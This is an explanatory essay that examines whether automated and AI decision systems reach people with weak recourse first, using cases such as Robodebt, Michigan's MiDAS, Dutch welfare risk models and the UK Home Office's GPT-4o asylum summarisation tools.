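# Where AI systems get deployed first and what that reveals about oversight

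## The claim and what it would take to prove it

The first deployment of an AI system is its earliest use outside a laboratory trial, where it has real consequences for people. Developers and public agencies often use staged deployment, in which they release the system to a small group and watch what happens before deciding whether to release it to a larger one. An operator may call the early use a pilot, meaning that it is limited in scale or duration and that its results will inform a decision about wider use. These approaches depend on somebody noticing if something goes wrong in the early group.

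A number of writers argue that new AI systems usually go first to welfare claimants, migrants, prisoners and civilians in war zones, who can do little in law about a decision that harms them. The UK Home Office, for example, has used a language model to summarise asylum seekers' interviews. If these writers are right, the practice is unfair to these people and could also hide faults in the systems. Those best placed to report a fault would be the least able to make anyone act on it, so a system could look safe at the end of its first stage because nobody had managed to complain.

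### Where the claim comes from

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks gave the claim its best-known form. She traces it to a conversation in 2000 with a young mother on public assistance, whom she calls Dorothy Allen, in the computer lab of a women's residence in Troy, New York. Electronic Benefit Transfer (EBT) cards, which resemble bank cards and carry food and cash benefits, were then fairly new. Allen found hers convenient but said her caseworker used the purchase records to track her movements and spending. When Eubanks looked shocked, Allen laughed at her and told her that middle-class professionals should pay attention because they were next.

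Eubanks retold the story in a 2014 essay for *The American Prospect*. She opens by describing poor women as "the test subjects for surveillance technology" and says poor Americans "already live in the surveillance future", in a passage reproduced in Patheos' *Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance?* She also gave the name low-rights environments to settings where people have little expectation that anyone will respect their rights. Her examples, quoted in Michigan Radio's *Technology & Opportunity*, include poor communities, repressive social programmes, dictatorships, and military and intelligence operations. Few people in such places expect political accountability or transparency.

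Four years later, Eubanks responded to the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here, only unevenly distributed. She took him to mean that the rich get it first. In Lebkowsky and Davidow's *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (2018), an online discussion of her book, she answered that with tools of surveillance and social control "the future comes first to the marginalized and exploited", naming poor and working-class communities, people of colour, migrants and people who live in war zones. She thinks the pattern is much older than computers. In UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023), an interview recorded in 2019, she recalled that when American laws stopped medical schools from paying for corpses stolen from middle-class graves, states gave the schools bodies from poorhouse graveyards for free.

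Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, made a parallel case about borders. Her report *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020) drew on interviews with more than 40 refugees, asylum seekers and other migrants in Belgium and Greece, and on 35 meetings with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. She described lie detectors, drones and risk scores at Europe's borders as experiments and linked them to a gap in legal protection, since politically stronger groups have access to redress and oversight that people crossing borders often lack. She went further than Eubanks on motive, arguing that states deliberately create legal black holes around migration technology to make room for experiments that "would not be allowed to occur in other spaces". Her later book, *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024), draws on years of travel in conflict zones as well as border regions, according to Tech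 Policy Press' *Petra Molnar on Migration in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Eubanks and Molnar both know their subjects well, and both start with the people subjected to these systems, which most technology policy research does not do. But a claim about who comes first requires comparing groups, and Eubanks's three main cases all come from services for poor people, while Molnar's come from migration control. Interviews within a group can establish what a system did to its members, but not when a similar system reached everyone else.

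### Four premises and an inference

Recourse here means a person's ability to learn of a decision, contest it before someone independent, have it suspended or reversed, and obtain compensation. People have weak recourse when one or more of those steps is missing or out of reach in practice. With that definition, the argument has four factual premises and an inference.

1. People with weak recourse meet new systems earlier than other people do.
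2. Their weak recourse is part of the reason.
3. Failures among them come to light later than failures among others.
4. The systems, or confidence in them, then pass to wider groups.
5. A quiet first stage among such people is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of proof. Showing that AI systems are used on some people earlier than on others requires the dates when the same type of system was first used on claimants and on, say, bank customers. Showing that weak recourse is part of the reason requires cases in which recourse differs while the rival explanations (tight budgets, heavy caseloads, the data an agency already holds) stay roughly constant. Anecdotes about border technology fall far short of this standard.

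Showing that errors are discovered late requires measuring the time between the first wrong decisions and the operator admitting or correcting them, and having something to compare it with. Spread from one agency to the next is probably the easiest part of the claim to document, because a product, a supplier or a favourable pilot report leaves a paper trail.

A first stage without complaints is weaker evidence of safety when the people harmed are less likely to complain. Suppose a pilot makes 100 wrong decisions, each harming one person who has an independent one-in-ten chance of making a complaint that reaches the operator. The chance that the operator receives no complaints is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000, so an operator who receives none can be fairly confident that there were not 100 wrong decisions. If each person's chance is instead one in a hundred, the probability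 of no complaints rises to 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, and their absence is very weak evidence of safety. These figures are invented and real complaints are not independent, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact figures or on independence.

That arithmetic does not depend on who gets a system first. Someone who rejects everything Eubanks and Molnar say about order could still accept that a lack of complaints during a pilot is weak evidence of safety when the people in it cannot complain. Order and spread determine how much this matters. If new systems seldom start with such people, the problem is rare. If the systems never spread beyond them, the false reassurance misleads nobody about anyone else's safety, though the first group still bears the harm.

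### The parts of recourse

Recourse has at least ten parts that can fail separately, so it is not a single quantity that people have more or less of.

To challenge a decision, a person first needs notice that it was made and that a machine was involved. They also need the reasons for it, since without them there is nothing definite to dispute. Standing is the legal capacity to bring a challenge, and legal help makes that capacity usable by somebody who is ill, detained or unable to read the language of the form. The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, whether the agency that alleges a fraud or the claimant who has to disprove it. Suspension pending appeal keeps the decision from taking effect during the dispute. Independent review puts the dispute before someone other than the body that made the decision. Compensation repairs the loss and gives the operator a financial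 reason to avoid causing another.

The other two parts, the ability to leave and political voice, lie outside the legal process. Dissatisfied customers can often leave, and an operator that loses them learns something even if none of them complains. Welfare claimants mostly cannot leave. Eubanks told UVA Data Points that they hand over their data under conditions that are officially voluntary but hardly consensual, because a parent who refuses gets no food stamps, and a parent who cannot feed a child risks an investigation by child protective services. Political voice is the ability to get a system changed for everyone, through elections, the press or organised protest.

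Omega Young's case shows how unevenly these parts can be spread. In 2006 Indiana set out to automate eligibility decisions for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash assistance. Young, who lived in Evansville, missed a telephone appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She tried to tell her local caseworker, but the system recorded a failure to cooperate and the state cut off her cover. She appealed and won, but she had lost her cover in the meantime, and the state restored her benefits on 2 March 2009, the day after she died. Indiana's recourse would have looked adequate if judged only by whether claimants could appeal.

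Political voice did eventually work in Indiana. According to an interview with Eubanks in *The End of Trust* (McSweeney's, 2018), a collection on surveillance and privacy, the state issued a million denials in the first three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. Claimants spoke at town halls, journalists followed, and the state ended its ten-year contract with IBM after about three years. Eubanks thinks the campaign succeeded partly because the failures had begun to affect people's grandparents, who were on Medicaid in nursing homes. So the correction came once the harm reached families with more political weight. It is harder to say whether three years counts as late, because we have no comparison with a private insurer that wrongly refused customers on that scale. Such an insurer might have faced lawsuits within months, or might not.

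### First, most heavily, most harshly

Writers on this subject often switch between three claims that need different evidence: that a group encounters a technology before others do, encounters more of it, or suffers worse consequences from it. The Century Foundation makes a claim about amount when it describes surveillance as "heaviest" in communities already disadvantaged by poverty, race or immigration status. So does Eubanks, who writes in a passage reproduced by the Social Science Research Council that oppressed groups bear "a much heavier burden" of monitoring and sorting. The description of her book that the council carries makes a claim about severity, saying that the most invasive and punitive systems are aimed at the poor. These claims about amount and severity could all be true of a technology that reached the poor last.

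The EBT card is a good test because the whole argument grew out of it. Bank customers had carried cards that logged their purchases for years before Dorothy Allen got hers. In Troy, though, an official with power over the cardholder's income could read the log and ask about it, which was new. The card is therefore a strong example of harsher use but a poor example of earlier use. Michigan Radio quotes Eubanks half conceding this when she describes marginalised people as "both on the cutting edge of surveillance, and stuck in its backwaters". Michigan Radio does claim that closed-circuit cameras went to poor neighbourhoods before richer ones, but it gives no dates.

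Whether deployment is staged depends only on the order in which different groups are exposed to a system. Heavy or harsh use is a reason to object to a system on grounds of justice, and perhaps a stronger one than early use, but it does not make the people subjected to it a test group for others.

Claims about motive need the same care. Molnar describes a deliberate choice, but Eubanks is wary of that reading. In the later part of Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck's discussion *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (2018), she argued that intent matters much less than impact. Two of her three cases, a housing registry in Los Angeles and a child-welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had well-meaning designers who were mostly open about their methods and kept the tools under public control. She still judged the results punitive. She also complicates the link to weakness, telling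 UVA Data Points that such systems crack down on poor and working people because those people are powerful and numerous, not because they are helpless.

Weak recourse could also shape the order of deployment without anyone intending it. Suppose that agencies and companies try new systems on all sorts of people, and that those with lawyers and votes get the bad ones stopped early. The bad systems that remain will then be concentrated among people who could not stop them, and the pattern will later look planned. Evidence of a deliberate choice should appear in memos, tenders and the selection of sites, whereas the unplanned process should leave abandoned projects among people who were able to object.

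### Fixed rules and learned models

Several of the best-documented cases involve no machine learning. In fixed-rule automation, a person writes the rules and the computer applies them, for example by refusing any application that lacks a signature. With machine learning, developers train a model on past examples, and it then classifies new cases that nobody wrote a rule for. Molnar's report treats both as automated decision-making, which is reasonable for a study of their effects on people, but the difference matters for any lesson about AI.

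Eubanks's cases fall at different points along this line, judging by Harvard Law School's account of a talk she gave. Indiana automated an application process under a rule that treated any mistake, including one by staff at the privately run call centres or the document scanning centre, as the applicant's refusal to cooperate. Los Angeles computes a vulnerability score for homeless people from an intrusive survey and uses it to match them with housing. Allegheny County scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect using statistical regression, a simple relative of machine learning that estimates from past records how much each factor should count.

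The fixed-rule cases are good evidence about institutions, because who receives a system early, who carries the burden of proof and how long an agency can ignore complaints depend far more on law, money and politics than on how the software works. Fixed rules don't have to be punitive, and what Indiana did with its rules was a policy decision. Jon Lebkowsky, who worked on an eligibility system in Texas in the 1980s and 1990s, told Eubanks in an exchange recorded by Davidow and colleagues that the system's rules had made it difficult for a caseworker to be punitive, and equally difficult to give anything beyond the prescribed support.

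They are much weaker evidence about how AI fails. A bad rule fails the same way every time, so a single lawyer who finds it can explain thousands of wrong decisions. A learned model's errors are scattered across cases with no obvious common cause, and they can change when the developer retrains it. Its individual errors are also harder to prove. A hospital record was enough to show that Young's refusal was a mistake. But a family in Allegheny County with a high risk score and no history of abuse cannot show that the score was wrong, because a high risk of abuse doesn't mean that abuse will happen. Even with a lawyer and an independent tribunal, the family would have trouble identifying the error. It took three years and a million denials to undo a rule that anyone could read, so there is little reason to expect people to discover a model's mistakes sooner when each one looks like bad luck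 on its own.

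## Welfare claimants and the burden of proof

Welfare claimants have some of the best formal recourse of the groups that Eubanks and Molnar write about. In most rich countries they can ask for a review, appeal to a tribunal, complain to an ombudsman and, with money or a willing lawyer, go to court. Several large automated schemes still went wrong for years while these routes were all open. In the worst of them, the agency could act on suspicion alone, and the claimant had to prove the suspicion wrong.

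### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits through a scheme popularly known as Robodebt. The main account of it is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). A royal commission is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence.

For years, the department had compared the income people on benefits declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch was a reason to look at a file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. In February 2015, officials proposed instead to process 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. The government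 adopted the plan in its May 2015 budget as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Under the new process, the department wrote to the person, telling them to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights of the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. It then compared each fortnight's average with the income a person could have before their benefit fell. If the average was higher, the department treated the person as overpaid and demanded the money back, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

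Australian law bases benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so averaging gives the right answer only when pay is steady. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13, and claims benefits only while she is out of work. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was out of work, although she had truthfully declared none.

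Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These three figures are invented.) On a fortnightly income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay in the half-year when she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the debt.

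Cases like hers were common. In *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford cites official figures showing that pay varied from one pay period to the next for about 53 per cent of Australian casual workers in 2014. He also quotes someone who worked full-time for six months and then became a student, and whose earnings the department spread over the whole year.

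Officials deliberately moved the burden of proof to welfare recipients. According to James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, the officials' February 2015 minute to ministers listed requiring recipients to supply evidence that the record was right as a feature of the plan. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and others would not help. The Royal Commission found that staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. The letters went to the last address on file, which was often out of date for former claimants. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. According to the department, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76 per cent of those who had been through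 the online system.

The department could have predicted this from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so averaging would decide most of the remaining cases. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. After a limited release that ended with about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The submission that went to cabinet in March 2015 left averaging out and said that no new legislation was needed. By January 2017 newspapers had reported many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the national council of welfare charities had written to the minister to explain the error. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government,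 reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules correctly reflected the law, and ministers then cited that report when answering critics.

The scheme survived even though people complained and some of them won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging could not prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so later claimants could not cite them. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and officials left the draft unfinished. When a claimant, Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

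A second Federal Court case, brought by a claimant named Amato, and advice from the Solicitor-General finally stopped the scheme. On 19 November 2019, about five years after the first legal warning, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled what remained unpaid.

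Compensation has taken longer still. An early settlement of the class action paid about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost of the scheme to the government of more than A$2.4 billion, well above the promised savings.

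An outside reviewer that relies on the agency under review for its facts can be misled, which explains the Ombudsman's failure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

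A 2016 law also abolished the six-year limit on suing to recover welfare debts, a protection that other debtors keep. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit, and saw no reason to put welfare recipients "on any different footing from other debtors". This is about the clearest evidence in the affair that claimants had weaker recourse than other people, because both groups being compared are debtors. The Commission also proposed a clear route to review for anyone subject to an automated decision, publication of the rules behind such decisions, and a body with power to audit the systems. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government has accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

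### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency had used much the same shortcut two years earlier. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live on 1 October 2013. According to the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS compared benefit records with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the system spread them evenly over the 13 weeks of the quarter, so anyone who had drawn benefit in that quarter could appear to have cheated.

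Robodebt accused people of owing money, whereas MiDAS accused them of fraud. MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers to the second question. Certain answers, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the person had denied any intent. Failing to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post had the same result. The agency searched up to six years back and kept writing to addresses from which the post office had already returned its letters. The penalty was two to four times the alleged overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She had 30 days to appeal, and many claimants learned of the finding only after that deadline.

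The consulting firm CSG had proposed the income spreading, and it advised the agency to "reverse" a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. In other respects the agency was harsher than CSG advised. CSG wanted an examiner to review each recommended decision and the form to make clear that a reply was required. The same court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* records that the new questionnaire did not tell people that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud.

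The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after claimants had sued. The usually quoted error rate of 93 per cent is the share of cases the agency overturned in a first review of 22,427, as reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The review covered about 42 per cent of the 53,633 cases that Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) says the system had flagged, and no account describes the reviewed cases as a random sample.

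*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives a better figure, from the complete review of all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong. In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than the headline rate implies, but it could not judge intent because it had no test for it.

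The same figures show how little a right to appeal can do when the accused has to start the process. Claimants appealed in 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total. The rest let the findings stand, although most of those findings were wrong and carried heavy penalties. Still, nearly 5,000 appeals is a lot for one programme, and Michigan, like Australia, had plenty of warning from the minority who objected.

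The extent of human involvement in these decisions is disputed. During the litigation the agency estimated that only 14.8 per cent of the findings might have been fully automatic, but in its 2017 review it attributed 64 per cent of the unappealed cases to the computer. Part of the gap must come from differing definitions. The gap also matters less than it seems, because staff who made decisions by hand followed the same "logic trees", the fixed if-then rules built into the software.

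Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced its final approval in January 2024. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that it covers about 3,000 people, but the state's unemployment agency says computer errors led to false accusations against about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. In the federal case, the judge accepted that many claimants had legitimate grievances but would not let them sue as a group because their experiences of the system differed too much.

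### The Dutch childcare scandal and SyRI

The role of software is harder to determine in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which concerned an allowance that the tax authority pays towards the cost of childcare. Under a strict reading of the law, parents had to repay the whole year's allowance if even a small part of their own share of the cost was undocumented. This could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Officials also targeted whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

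From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model to score applications, and staff checked those with high scores without knowing what had raised them. One variable was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role remains unclear and that the authority abandoned it once the scandal broke. The model helped to decide which parents had to produce their paperwork. The law, and the courts that applied it, imposed ruinous debts over missing receipts, and a parent picked at random would have faced the same demand. The scandal is therefore much stronger evidence about burdens of proof than about machine learning.

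SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch programme for picking out people to investigate. A law in force from 2014 let agencies pool records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing, and run a risk model over them. The agencies used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the model or its indicators, so the judges could not check how it worked, and its error rate remains unknown. The people it flagged were not automatically notified. Civil liberties groups and a trade union won the case by challenging the law itself, so they did not have to prove that the system had misjudged anyone. A flagged resident contesting an individual score could hardly have met that burden.

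### Audits of learned models

Rotterdam's fraud score is the best documented of the learned models, because the city eventually gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code. It also accidentally handed over the training data inside a file of charts. The city had used the model since 2017, with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking benefit rules. Each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to show bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

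The model combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and used 315 pieces of information, some of which were caseworkers' impressions, including comments on appearance. To find out what drove the scores, the journalists copied the training data, changed one characteristic for everyone in the copy, and ran it through the model again. Scoring everyone as a woman and then as a man, for example, isolates the effect of gender because nothing else about them changes. The journalists counted a person as flagged if the score fell in the range of the top 10 per cent.

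People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as likely as men. These effects added up, so a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man. Youth raised the score more than any other characteristic, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

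These results show which groups the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong to flag them. The journalists did not have the outcomes of past investigations, so they could not test whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Rotterdam nonetheless accepted the main finding and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021, and told the journalists it was working on a replacement. The model's code included a script to check for over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had not used.

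Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, screened new applications for social assistance using only 15 characteristics, which excluded gender and nationality. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants of non-Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data until the gap shrank. In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications for about three months. This time it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city dropped it that November. A council of welfare recipients that advises the city had opposed the project from early on. The pilot was a useful test because the city compared the model with caseworkers, measured its errors and acted on the result.

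Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model from 2013 to select claims for investigation, including claims for the benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. An official inspectorate concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, and the agency disputed its analysis. Journalists at *Svenska Dagbladet* and their partners later obtained the inspectorate's data on about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, some of whom the agency had picked at random. Because the data included outcomes and a random group for comparison, the journalists could measure how often the model wrongly flagged people, which the Rotterdam audit could not do. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency defended the system as lawful and refused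 to explain how it worked, arguing that an explanation would help cheats.

### What the agencies can say for themselves

Agencies have a serious case for using automated systems to select claims for review. Some claimants cheat, and many more make mistakes. An agency with hundreds of thousands of records cannot read them all, so a person or a system has to choose which ones to check, and people choose badly too.

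Rotterdam's figures support the first of these points more strongly than critics tend to admit. When the city picked recipients at random, it found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. Those breaches include honest errors, and Australia's Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud there was minuscule. But an agency that finds something wrong in one file out of five has a reason to check, and Rotterdam's officials pointed out that finding mistakes early spares claimants a bigger bill later.

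Caseload is a weaker argument for automation than it seems. Australia's old method covered about 20,000 files a year, while the Robodebt plan covered hundreds of thousands of mismatches. But the Royal Commission thought those 20,000 files had probably yielded most of the money, because officers had started with the largest discrepancies. The many remaining files contained little debt, and many of the sums recovered from them may have been too small to cover the cost of collection.

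The agencies are largely right about human bias. Before and alongside the model, Rotterdam chose people to investigate through anonymous tips and "theme" investigations, which might cover every young man on welfare in one neighbourhood. These methods were no fairer than a score, and the model learned from their results. According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, then 1,000 investigations would find about 315 breaches instead of 210, and the number of people investigated needlessly would fall from 790 to 685. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". It was somewhat better than that on the city's own figures, but the gain meant repeatedly sending investigators to migrant mothers.

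In Michigan, 44 per cent of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled were wrong. That is a terrible rate for accusations of fraud, but it is about half the rate for findings the computer had made alone. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty.

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) rejects the agencies' case. Drawing on cases from nine countries, including Australia, the Netherlands and Sweden, it calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that there is little published evidence that these systems work, and that no technical repair can remove the bias because the data will always reflect past discrimination. Amsterdam's failed attempt fits that argument, but one failure does not prove that every attempt must fail. A simpler remedy, requiring the agency to prove the debt or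 fraud before it takes any money, would have helped in most of these cases. A poor selection method would still waste investigators' time and put people through needless interviews, but it would no longer bankrupt them.

### Who had met these systems before

Little of the technology was new. Australia had matched tax and benefit data for years, and its officers had sometimes averaged a person's pay, often with that person's agreement. The new step was to treat the average as proof unless the claimant could rebut it. Australian claimants were not the first to face this, because Michigan had been spreading wages over 13 weeks since 2013. Michigan's system, MiDAS, which the court said was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", ran on GenTAX, an off-the-shelf product that FAST Enterprises had already sold to state revenue departments for collecting taxes. The software had therefore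 been used on taxpayers first, though without the rules that Michigan put into it.

Scoring models were used on people with more power before they were used on welfare claimants. American lenders were scoring loan applicants statistically by the late 1950s, about sixty years before Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients. Loan applicants also had more protection, because US law has since the 1970s entitled them to the reasons for a refusal, while Rotterdam residents flagged by the model had no way to get a meaningful explanation. On this evidence, Eubanks is right that claimants face harsher versions of these systems but wrong that they face them first.

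Some of the people in these schemes were neither poor nor marginalized. Dutch childcare allowance and the Swedish benefit for parents of sick children both go to working parents, including some who are financially comfortable. Many of Robodebt's targets had stopped claiming benefits years earlier and were back at work when the letter came. They could vote, and many had a steady income, but they still had to find payslips from years such as 2011.

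## Migrants and decisions made without notice

People targeted by Robodebt at least received a demand they could dispute. Asylum seekers in the UK learn the result of their claim, and the reasons if it fails, but are not told that a language model may have summarised their interview for the official who decided it. Anna Turley, the minister for border security and asylum, wrote in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used". *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes her letter and adds that claimants are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary made from it.

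Refused claimants can usually appeal to an independent tribunal, but if they don't know that a summary exists, they cannot ask for a copy or complain that it is wrong. If they win, the Home Office learns that the decision was bad but not whether the summary contributed to it.

### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

A caseworker deciding an asylum claim works mainly from the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises the relevant country notes. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model through a Microsoft service, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the product of a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

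Both tools write new text, so either can leave something out or change its meaning. Suppose a woman says in her interview that police detained her twice, and the summary mentions one detention. If her written statement refers to two, a caseworker relying on the summary may think she has changed her story and stop believing her. (The example is invented, but asylum claims often turn on whether the official believes the claimant.)

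Outsiders can more easily catch an error in the search tool, because the Home Office publishes its country notes and a lawyer can compare them with a refusal letter. Such an error could also do more damage, since the same wrong answer about a country could affect many of the people who have fled it.

### What the pilots tested

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools. The summarising tool had two eight-week trials in 2024, in two decision-making units that took part because they were available. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first trial and 45 in the second, with 15 in the comparison group each time. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Caseworkers with the tool spent 23 minutes less on each transcript on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

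Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The often-quoted finding that 23 per cent of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries comes from a survey with 26 usable replies, so it represents only six people, though they had doubts about summaries that a specialist had already checked. The Home Office left out replies from the second trial, in which only six of the 45 caseworkers answered the survey.

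Only 42 per cent of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The summary also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who suspected a mistake had to search the transcript for the passage.

The Home Office sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard. Reviewers did not attribute any of the substandard decisions to the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the Home Office gave no sample size in its evaluation and said the pilot was too small to test fully for different effects on different groups of claimants. The result also applies only to summaries that specialists had approved, and this screening contributed substantially to it.

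The search tool had a separate trial from October to December 2024, with 50 users and a comparison group of 30. It saved an average of 37 minutes a case. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, and only two of the 39 people surveyed lacked confidence in its accuracy. Just over half wanted to keep using it.

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and evaluating the tools fully afterwards.

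### The checks after rollout

The search tool went to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summarising tool followed in April 2026. The second release must have come late in the month, because on 20 April Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament that the summarising tool was still not in operational use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*.

Critics of the rollout have relied on two figures from the same sample: the Home Office checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries, and 45 of the 203 it checked failed. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, subject specialists checked the 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and the percentage comes from dividing 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases.

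That estimate is rough because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The 70,000 comes from multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. Some cases may not have produced a summary, and the tool was rolled out in late April, so the period was closer to three months than four. If the tool had produced only 20,000 summaries, the Home Office would have checked 1 per cent of them.

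The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mostly on the size of the sample, not its share of the total. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, 45 failures would put the tool's true failure rate between about 16 and 28 per cent, but nothing published establishes that they were random. The share matters much more for the claimants, because in the pilot a specialist stopped bad summaries before they reached anyone, whereas after the rollout nearly all of them went to caseworkers unchecked.

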